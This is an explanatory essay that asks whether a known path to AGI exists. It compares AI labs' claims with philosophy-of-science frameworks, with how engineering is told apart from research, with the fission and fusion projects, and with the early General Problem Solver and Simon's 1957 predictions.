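# Is There a Known Path to AGI? What AI's Research Programmes Have Claimed and Delivered

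## What it means to know a path to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, whereas a chess program matches them at one. Researchers have wanted to build one since the 1950s. Several times since, some have announced that they had the method and only needed to carry it out, while colleagues thought something basic was still missing. The dispute now has large practical consequences because the idea of AGI has "steered trillions of dollars in investment", as Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026.

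Two co-founders of OpenAI gave seemingly opposite answers in 2025 to whether anyone knows how to build AGI. In January Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his blog, that the company was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In November Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and then founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that the field was "back to the age of research". He thought present methods would keep improving, but that nobody knew how to build the kind of system that mattered.

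### Four claims that travel together

Statements like these tend to combine four claims. The first is that AGI is possible, and the second is that it will arrive by a certain date. The third, a path claim, is that a named method will produce AGI if developed further. The fourth is that people can plan the remaining work, which means listing the steps, estimating their cost and putting them in order.

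Someone can be right about some of these four claims and wrong about others. Suppose the owner of a house with a leaking roof says that the leak can be fixed, that the house will be dry by winter, that new tiles above the stain will stop the leak, and that the work will take two days. If the water comes in at the chimney and runs along a beam, the tiles won't stop it. The two-day estimate fails too, because nobody can predict how long it will take to find the hole. The house may still be dry by winter if a neighbour happens to find the hole in October, even though the owner's method was wrong. A roofer who knows about chimneys might name the right repair but miss the date by a month because of rain.

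Altman and Sutskever differ less on some of the four than the headlines suggest.

| Claim | Altman, January 2025 | Sutskever to Patel, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | Yes, and OpenAI's founders already believed so when they started | Yes: people learn this well, which proves that it can be done |
| It will come by a certain date | No date for AGI; the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person |
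| A named method will produce it | OpenAI knows how, but Altman names no method | Current methods will "peter out" short of the goal |
| People can plan the remaining work | In part: he expects more "twists and turns" | No: researchers have to try ideas and see which hold up |

Both positions are hard to check. Altman claims a path without naming a method, so whatever ends up working can pass for the one he had in mind. His post also shows that people can believe AGI is possible long before they know how to build it. By his account, the founders believed in the possibility almost nine years earlier and still had to "figure out how to build it". Sutskever put a date on a system whose principle he said nobody had established. He told Patel that he had opinions about the missing principle but could not discuss them, so outsiders cannot tell how he arrived at his figures of 5 and 20 years.

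### The choice of definition

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled that the term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed too far, to projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue. A loose term was good enough to rally a field, but anyone who claims to know a path to AGI has to define AGI, and the laboratories define it differently.

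OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a similar definition from 1997, which required machines to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Applying OpenAI's definition means finding out which jobs the systems do better than the people who held them. According to The Decoder, which relied on reporting by The Information, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also required the systems to be able to earn early investors around $100 billion.

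Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed a scale instead. It separately rates how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. An "Emerging" AGI performs as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds for the higher levels: "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo ranks as a narrow Virtuoso, while the language models of about 2024 reached only the Emerging level. Scientific American observed that Morris and her colleagues did not specify which tasks count, how many of them make a system general, or how to measure the human performance used for comparison.

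*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also written largely at Google DeepMind, gives a third, shorter definition: roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The paper treats this as equivalent to "Competent", but the two are not quite the same. The median human cannot write a computer program, so almost any program that runs would meet this standard, while matching the median skilled programmer is much harder.

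These differences affect whether existing machines count as AGI. Genewein and colleagues credit AI with a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and with translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They call current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to be AGI. Yet when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that it had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He was using a loose standard. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI had arrived years earlier with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had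 trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who pursued AGI before the companies took up the term, thought even the models of 2026 fell short, since a truly intelligent system would need to read far less.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) made the point more systematically by testing one claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under the family that measures task performance. It did not hold under three others, and the economic family gave no answer without data on how far machines had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it measures it.

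Researchers disagree even about numerical definitions of AGI. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues defined it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scored models from 0 to 100%. GPT-4 (2023) got 27% and GPT-5 (2025) got 58%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that these scores are plain means of ten abilities, so great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another.

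Altman's phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" presumably refers to the charter, and hence to paid work. Sutskever, his fellow OpenAI founder, rejected that kind of target. He told Patel that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning, which means learning from experience in use after training ends. He wanted a system that could learn any job, and he expected companies on the present course to earn "stupendous revenue" without building one. Both men could be right, since OpenAI's methods could lead to machines that outdo people at most paid work while nobody yet knows how to build one that learns as a person does.

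### How laboratories make a current model

A claim to know a path to AGI has to name a method, and most such claims from the 2020s concern the method used to build large language models. It starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next word in a passage of text. A computer compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this across an enormous body of writing. Researchers track progress by the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on.

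Predicting the next word of a physics textbook takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and the network acquires some of both. Sutskever told Patel that companies took to this kind of training because it is predictable. Nobody has to choose the data, since more of everything helps, and a firm that pays for more data and more compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) can be fairly sure of a better model. The drawback is that the supply of text is finite.

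The next stage is reinforcement learning. Trainers give the model a problem, such as a programming task, and it may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps of reasoning and action to produce a solution. A grader scores the solution, and the training procedure uses that single score to make every step more or less likely in future. In this simple form, the model learns nothing until the attempt is over, and then only a little, so this stage needs a lot of compute. In November 2025, Sutskever thought, based on what people in the field were posting online, that companies already used more compute for it than for pretraining. Someone also has to invent the problems, which brings back the choice of training data that pretraining had removed. Sutskever suspected that teams take ideas for problems from the tests they want the model to do well on, and that this partly explains why models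 do better on tests than at work.

Engineers build more conventional software around the trained model that lets it run a search or another program, read the result, and store notes to reread later. The numbers inside the network normally stay fixed during this use, so the notes serve as reminders and do not amount to continual learning. GPT-6 Astra shows how far this software has come. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes Astra as working across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, whereas developers once had to build a separate connection for each application. The training stages have grown too. Fried reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors for Astra's training run and, for the first time, gave other models a significant part in supervising it.

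Someone who says that "scaling" leads to AGI may mean training larger networks on more text, doing more reinforcement learning, or letting systems run longer with better tools. Within about five years, the emphasis moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning. An earlier claim that scaling was the path has held up if this shift counts as developing the same method further, but not if it counts as a new method under the old name.

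### Lakatos and the research programme

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos addressed the general form of this problem in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He argued that scientists work within research programmes, rather than testing theories one at a time and dropping those that fail. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members agree to keep, and a protective belt of further assumptions that they revise when predictions fail.

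In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed its existence, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein explained it in 1915 with a different theory of gravity. Lakatos called a research programme progressive when its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating when its members only revise their secondary assumptions afterwards to fit what others have found.

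In AI, the counterpart of predicting a new fact is announcing a new ability before the system that has it exists. A laboratory's programme is progressive in this sense if the laboratory says what its next system will do and then delivers it. The programme is degenerating if the laboratory explains each shortfall by a missing component, adds the component and then falls short somewhere else, even if its products sell well.

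The result of applying the scheme depends heavily on how the core is defined. If the core of the present programme is that pretraining alone will yield AGI, the laboratories abandoned it when they turned to reinforcement learning. If it is that large networks will acquire human abilities given enough data and compute, that turn revised only the belt. If it is merely that machines can learn, hardly any result could count against it. It is fairest to use the core as the programme's members stated it before they knew how things would turn out.

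Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme. Such a programme can recover, and he allowed its members to stay with it as long as they kept an honest public record of how it was doing. Paul Feyerabend objected that this standard gives no advice, because if it is reasonable to wait, it may be reasonable to wait a little longer. His objection is sound against anyone who hopes to learn from Lakatos which method will reach AGI. It has less force if Lakatos's terms are used more modestly, to judge what a programme's members were entitled to claim on a given date, based on their record by then.

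## How engineering is told apart from basic research

People who claim to know a path to AGI often add that only engineering remains. To check this, an outsider needs some way to tell engineering from research. People in other fields have drawn that line in different places, for different purposes. Statisticians wanted to count spending, a space agency to decide what is ready to fly, a political scientist to change how governments think about science, and an aeronautical engineer to explain what his profession knows.

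### Four ways of drawing the line

To measure research and development (R&D), national statistical offices mostly follow the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. The manual divides R&D into three types. Basic research is done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, with no particular use in view. Applied research is also done to gain new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and produces some new knowledge, to make or improve a product or process. In one of the manual's examples, a chemist who studies a class of reactions that form polymers is doing basic research. Tuning one of those reactions to yield a polymer with certain properties is applied research, and scaling up the tuned reaction from the laboratory is experimental development.

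The OECD counts work as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Uncertainty matters most for claims that there is a known path to AGI. At the start of an R&D project, nobody can say precisely what it will produce, how much it will cost or how long it will take. An architect designing a standard building faces little uncertainty of this kind. A software project counts as R&D only if completing it also depends on a scientific or technological advance. Development ends when the work is no longer novel and becomes routine, and the OECD concedes that finding this point takes "engineering judgement".

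Under these rules, "only engineering remains" can mean that what's left is experimental development, which can still run late or fail, or routine work to a known design, which is much less likely to fail. The OECD also classifies research by its purpose, which causes confusion in arguments about AGI. A company that looks for an unknown principle of learning so that it can sell the result is doing applied research by the OECD's definition, even if nobody knows whether the principle exists. Critics who say that AGI needs basic research usually mean that a principle is missing, whatever the company's purpose.

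NASA rates how mature a technology is on a scale of technology readiness levels. The scale began in the 1980s with seven levels, and a 1995 white paper extended it to nine, according to the National Academies. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, level 1 means that scientists have observed and reported the basic principles. At level 3, a team has shown in the laboratory that the critical function works. At level 6, it has a prototype that deals with all the critical problems of scale, and at level 9, the system has flown on real missions. NASA typically wants a technology to reach level 6 before building it into a flight system.

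The conditions for leaving a level are useful well beyond spaceflight. To leave any level from 3 to 8, a team must document test results that agree with its own predictions. By this standard, a device that works far better than expected is a problem as well as a success, because its makers evidently did not understand it. However, a technology's rating does not indicate how long it will take to reach the next level.

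The political scientist Donald Stokes doubted that a single line separates basic from applied research. His book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, published by Brookings, attacked that division, which Vannevar Bush, the US government's wartime head of research, had made a foundation of American policy. Stokes classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether it seeks a use. Niels Bohr's work on the atom sought only understanding, and Thomas Edison's work on the light bulb sought only a use. Louis Pasteur pursued both, laying the foundations of microbiology while working on practical problems.

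*RIP: The Basic/Applied Research Dichotomy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that Stokes still sorted research by people's motives when they did it. Its example is the transistor. The physicists at Bell Labs had to invent a working transistor to demonstrate the transistor effect, so the same work produced a discovery and an invention. If research and engineering mix this closely, we can infer little about whether an AI laboratory knows the path to AGI from the fact that it still does research.

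In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti separated normal from radical design, the distinction that comes closest to the dispute over AGI. Before the jet, the designer of a normal aircraft engine took for granted that it would have pistons, burn petrol and run on a four-stroke cycle. The task, often hard, was to get more power or save weight. The people who built the first jet engines could assume very little of this. Vincenti wrote that in radical design, the designer has never seen such a device, may not know how it works, and has "no presumption of success". He added that many projects fall between the two.

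A normal designer also starts with an operational principle, which is an account of how a device's parts work together to achieve its purpose. Vincenti shared the term with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose remarks on the subject are collected in *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026). Polanyi held that a discovery adds to our knowledge of nature while an invention adds an operational principle, and he noted that patent law protects only the invention. Physics can establish the conditions under which a machine will run and explain why it broke down, but the machine's purpose is not a concept in physics. In a lecture of the early 1960s, Polanyi added that to claim an invention is to claim that its maker will overcome every difficulty of developing it, including the commercial ones, and that only practice can test this. A path claim is similar, except that people make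 it before there is a machine to test.

### Five tests for a path claim

These schemes yield five tests that can be used to judge claims about a machine that does not exist yet, though nobody designed the schemes for this. The selection is this reference's own, and other people might reasonably choose differently.

| Test | What the claimant should be able to show | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
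| A checkable goal | Other people can tell whether the finished system has reached it | Polanyi, who defined a technology partly by the advantage it brings; NASA's defined operating environments |
| A principle shown to work | A device or experiment, even a small one, in which the critical function works | Polanyi and Vincenti; NASA's level 3 |
| A list of what remains | The missing parts and the problems of scale, with a way to tackle each | Polanyi's view that every part of a machine has a reason one can state; NASA's level 6 |
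| Performance forecasts that come true | Predictions that the team wrote down before the test | NASA's conditions for leaving a level |
| A usable estimate of cost and time | A range narrow enough to base a decision on | The OECD's criterion of uncertainty |

Stokes cautions against treating research as a sign of ignorance, but he gives no test for telling engineering from basic research. Among the tests, having a working principle matters more than having a good budget. A team with a working principle knows its path in an important sense even if its budget is bad, but without one it has only planned a search, however detailed the budget. Some philosophers argue that nobody can predict discoveries, even in principle. Two large twentieth-century projects show that a project can pass one test and fail another.

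### The fission bomb, 1939 to 1945

Physicists had the principle of the fission bomb within months of discovering fission. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had measured that each split releases more than one new neutron on average, so one split could set off others. Bohr concluded that slow neutrons mainly split uranium-235, a light form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls suggested that about a kilogram of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. This confirmed that the chain reaction worked, but it was slow and controlled, so it did not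 prove that a bomb would explode.

The goal was easy to check, and what remained to be done was fairly clear. The largest task was making the material, since in 1942 nobody had produced more than tiny quantities of nearly pure uranium-235 or of plutonium, the other possible explosive. American planners could separate uranium-235 with centrifuges, with electromagnets or by pushing a gas through porous barriers, or they could make plutonium in reactors that used either graphite or heavy water. They couldn't tell which of these five methods would work best, so in May 1942 they decided to pursue them all. They gave up on the centrifuge within the year and later added a different method of separation. By 1945 the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were passing partly enriched material from one to the next.

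The list was also incomplete. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos found that plutonium from a reactor gives off too many stray neutrons for the planned design, in which a gun would fire one piece of the metal into another. The bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. That summer Los Alamos reorganised around implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and it tested such a bomb in July 1945. In the physicists' betting pool before the test, guesses ranged from a dud to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual yield was about 20,000. But they trusted their calculations for the uranium bomb so much that the Army dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test.

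Estimates of cost and time were poor. In July 1941 the British MAUD committee thought that a separation plant would cost about £5 million (some $20 million at the time) and that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the American leaders, guessed that pursuing all five methods would cost perhaps $500 million. By the end of 1945 the project had cost nearly $2 billion.

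In *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, Tsao uses the atomic bomb as the model of work that applies existing knowledge to a new use. This fits the chain reaction but understates how much the project had to learn about plutonium. In 1942 the project's leaders could fairly have said that they knew how to build a bomb, but they did not know which factory would supply the material or what that factory would cost, so they paid for several at once. Knowing the principle was not enough on its own, since German physicists knew it too and never came close to building a bomb.

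### Power from controlled fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. Hans Bethe explained in 1939 how it powers the sun, and in November 1952 the United States set it off in a hydrogen bomb. A power station needs a controlled fusion reaction that gives out more energy than it takes in. In 1957 the British engineer John Lawson published the condition for this. The easiest fuel is a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen. At 100 million degrees or more, its number of nuclei per cubic metre, multiplied by the number of seconds it holds its heat, has to exceed roughly 10²⁰. Success could therefore be checked at least as well as it could for the bomb.

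Forecasts of when fusion power would arrive did badly. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion by heat, but withdrew the claim within months because instabilities in the gas had produced the signal. The European machine JET reached 16 megawatts of fusion power in 1997 while taking in about 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. The partners in ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, planned in 2006 to switch it on in 2016, but by 2024 its managers were proposing 2034.

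Defenders of fusion blame its slow progress on a lack of money, with some justification. An American government plan of 1976 gave several dates for a demonstration power plant, from 1990 with the most generous budget to 2005 with a modest one, and no date at all if funding stayed roughly flat. Spending later fell below even the flat level, so nobody tested the dated forecasts. But later plans came to depend on a discovery that the 1976 plan could not have included. In 1982 Fritz Wagner and his colleagues at Garching in Germany unexpectedly found that the hot gas can jump into a state where it holds its heat about twice as long. ITER's design relies on that state.

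Polanyi's distinction helps explain why fusion took so much longer than fission. Physicists knew the relevant law of nature before the war, and the sun and later the hydrogen bomb proved that fusion works. They lacked an operational principle for a power station, meaning a demonstrated way to hold and heat the gas so that more useful energy comes out than goes in. They also had no inexpensive way to find one. Fermi's team tested a chain reaction with graphite bricks and lumps of uranium under a sports stand, whereas a fusion experiment often has to be large before researchers can learn how the gas behaves at that size. Sutskever's argument that people prove AGI possible has about the same force as pointing at the sun, because it makes the goal credible without showing how to reach it.

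### Whether knowing how requires a theory

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever gave one clue to the missing principle, a person's inner sense of how well a task is going, and then declined to discuss the principle. After the interview, the writer Oscar Davies complained that leading figures in AI talk at length about what AGI will do to the world but don't explain how anyone will build it. He wanted to know the engineering principles, and what intelligence, learning and thinking are. He concluded that nobody had presented a theory of how to build intelligent computers.

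The complaint contains two demands, one for an operational principle and one for a theory of intelligence. The first is fair by the standards of Polanyi and Vincenti, and a company's wish for secrecy is not a good reason to refuse it. An inventor who applies for a patent has to disclose the principle in exchange for a monopoly, so outsiders can judge it, whereas they can only take a secret principle on trust. Davies's evidence shows that the public has not seen a principle, but one may still exist. The demand for a theory of intelligence is harder to defend, and machine-learning researchers had already argued over something very similar.

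In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award at NIPS, a leading conference in the field, for a paper they had published ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced reported in *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017). He meant that researchers were piling up tricks that worked without understanding why. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they had not intended an insult and wanted better experiments more than they wanted mathematics, meaning the kind of controlled experiments that physicists use to take a complicated system apart.

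One of their examples concerns gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's numbers during training. People adjust the design of a network until gradient descent can train it. If someone then substitutes a procedure that reduces the training errors faster, the finished network may do worse on new data. So a team cannot improve one part and count on the others to work as before, which the designer of a piston engine could more or less do.

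Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have almost always come before their theory. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics, because theorists have little reason to study a complicated thing until it matters in practice. He said the demand for theory had also done harm, by leading researchers to drop neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, although it often did. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi largely conceded the point about theory. He agreed that alchemical methods were useful and said the problem was teaching, since newcomers could not learn from experts who never explained their tricks in small pieces.

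LeCun had the history of the steam engine right. James Watt was improving it by the 1760s, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Quanta Magazine (2021) likewise traces the laws of thermodynamics to a long and confusing period of experiment with engines. But all of LeCun's devices already existed when theorists began studying them. Watt started from an engine of Thomas Newcomen's type, which had been pumping water out of mines for half a century. His case shows that people can build and improve a machine without a theory of it. A path claim concerns a machine that nobody has built, and a theory would be much more useful there. Carnot's work led to the finding that an engine, however well made, can turn at most 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Watt could improve his engines without this theory, but he had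 no way to calculate the limit, which is about 20% for steam at 100°C and surroundings at 27°C.

Careful measurement can partly make up for a missing theory. The Wright brothers tested some 200 model wings in a wind tunnel in 1901 and designed their aeroplane from the results, long before anyone had a full theory of flight. AI laboratories similarly rely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. Predictions from such measurements are most reliable within the measured range. The essay *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares machine learning with cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical foundation. This comparison is less reassuring than the one with steam, because the makers of the old ciphers often believed them secure until somebody broke them.

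The ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert rejected LeCun's comparison. He told VentureBeat, in *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, that engineers had historically built on well-understood natural science, so a dam's designer knows what a larger dam will need. That describes modern dams but not early steam engines. He was still right that a theory lets a builder predict what will change as the thing gets bigger, and that nobody had such a theory for the abilities of language models.

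There was still no complete theory of deep learning in 2026. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that people train neural networks by methods found "largely through trial and error". They nevertheless expect a theory because researchers can inspect every number in a network and every step of its training. The difficulty is that so many parts interact. The theory developed so far has small practical uses, such as helping engineers find good training settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one.

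Most of what the laboratories know at present is how to run a procedure. In a 2023 talk quoted by VentureBeat, Sutskever said that his team did not build ChatGPT itself but "a process which builds the thing". Such knowledge is respectable. Polanyi thought that even steelmaking depends on know-how that nobody can fully put into words, and *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025) argues that knowing a method is a distinct part of what engineers know, which Vincenti had largely left out. The paper also points out that a method has a limited scope, and that its inventors cannot stop people from using it outside that scope. Its example is Six Sigma, a set of techniques for reducing defects in factories. Six Sigma became fashionable in the early 2000s, and companies began to apply it to product development, where one of them measured the distance between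 desks to find out who might be talking to whom.

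## The General Problem Solver and the predictions of 1957 to 1970

The first people to claim a method for making machines generally intelligent were Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist in Pittsburgh, and Allen Newell, who worked on computers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank. Simon made the claim in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, and the two men published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints long extracts from the speech.

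Until then, computers had mostly solved problems for which somebody knew a procedure that leads to the answer. Simon pointed out that most decisions in life have no known procedure. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words, not numbers, and has no formula for a good policy. Simon and Newell believed they now had "the elements of a theory" of how people cope with such problems. According to this theory, thinking means manipulating symbols, and people solve a problem by searching among the situations those manipulations can produce. They guide the search with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually shorten it but can mislead it. If the theory was right, a program with good enough heuristics could in principle tackle any problem, but Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

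### How means-ends analysis works

Newell and Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, turned the theory into a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. They first described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958). A user gives GPS a starting state, a goal and a set of operators, which are the permitted ways of changing one state into another. The user also supplies a table of which operators reduce which kinds of difference. GPS compares the current state with the goal, picks the most important difference, and looks up an operator that reduces it. If the operator can't be applied to the current state, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the state so that it can, and applies the same procedure to that subgoal.

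*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* gives a short example from logic. The task is to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "(Q or P) and R", using rules that rewrite a statement without changing its meaning.

1. R comes first in one statement and last in the other. GPS swaps the two sides of the "and" and gets "(if not P then Q) and R".
2. The left-hand parts still differ, because one contains "if" and the other "or". GPS tries a rule that converts between "or" and "and", but the rule doesn't fit an "if" statement. Getting rid of the "if" becomes a subgoal. GPS finds this no easier than the task it is already working on, and gives the subgoal up.
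3. It tries another rule, by which "if not P then Q" becomes "P or Q". The statement is now "(P or Q) and R".
4. Only the order of P and Q is wrong. GPS swaps them and finishes.

The same procedure can be applied outside logic. GPS also solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, using boat trips as operators. In the puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. By 1969 GPS had handled eleven kinds of problem, but a person had first worked out the states, the operators and the differences that mattered for each one.

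An earlier program by the same three men, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without any heuristics. Wang's program makes the Logic Theorist's result weaker evidence for the value of heuristics.

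Their confidence also rested on psychology. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that a program can serve as a theory of behaviour because it predicts exactly which problems a person will solve and how hard each will be. They asked people to think aloud while doing logic exercises and compared the transcripts with the steps their programs took. If people solved problems this way, the method had to be general, because people can solve many kinds of problems.

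### The four predictions

Simon's speech included four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996; AI proved far more famous conjectures in 2026 |
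| A computer will write music that critics credit with considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; in 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took a program's composition for genuine Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | Not by 1967 and not since, though such theories became important in the study of problem solving |

None of the four predictions came true by the deadline. The chess prediction came true 30 years late. The theorem prediction indisputably came true 59 years late, with the AI proofs of 2026, though people had stated the conjectures first. The other two are hard to score because Simon did not specify which critics would judge the music or how to count theories.

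Some contemporaries objected at once. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman, heavily criticized the speech. The society's journal printed a sarcastic reply, *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, that advised would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions.

Simon never withdrew his predictions. In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport asked him for a reference to the one about chess (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon replied that he considered the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. That is defensible if the point was to name things that computers would eventually do, but it doesn't justify the ten-year deadline or his assumptions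 about method. Deep Blue did search a tree of moves, as Simon had expected, but it relied much more on speed than on the selective rules of thumb he attributed to chess masters, and the AI systems of 2026 had learned from data.

### Which of the later quotations are genuine

Three later statements appear in almost every history of AI's early optimism. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources and found that some of the statements are considerably more reliable than others.

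Simon did write that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs on rough ground or face to face with customers, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting human-level AI. That reading seems too kind, because Simon was distinguishing what machines would be able to do from what would be economical to have them do, and he made no exceptions to his claim about their abilities.

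Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This quotation is also genuine. The prediction did not include a method, and a generation from 1967 would have run until the 1990s.

The most extreme prediction is probably not genuine and should not count against Minsky. Darrach (1970), in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted him as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context and that his team had never demonstrated the robot to Darrach. The article also misspells the robot's name, Shakey, and calls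 Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach added that other researchers had told him "give us 15 years", but that claim also rests on his word.

John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, was much more cautious by 1977. Muehlhauser found a quote in which he told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", that the Einsteins had to come first, and that this would take 5 to 500 years. In effect, McCarthy was saying that AI still lacked a basic discovery equivalent to the fission chain reaction.

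### Why search did not scale

If a problem takes *d* steps to solve and offers *b* choices at each step, there are *b*ᵈ possible paths. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. The table shows how long a computer would need to examine every line of play at a million positions a second, which is far faster than any machine of the 1950s.

| Moves ahead, counting both players | Lines of play | Time needed |
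|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 thousand trillion | 87 years |

Faster hardware helps little, because each extra move multiplies the work by 35. A machine a thousand times as fast could look fewer than two moves further ahead in the same time.

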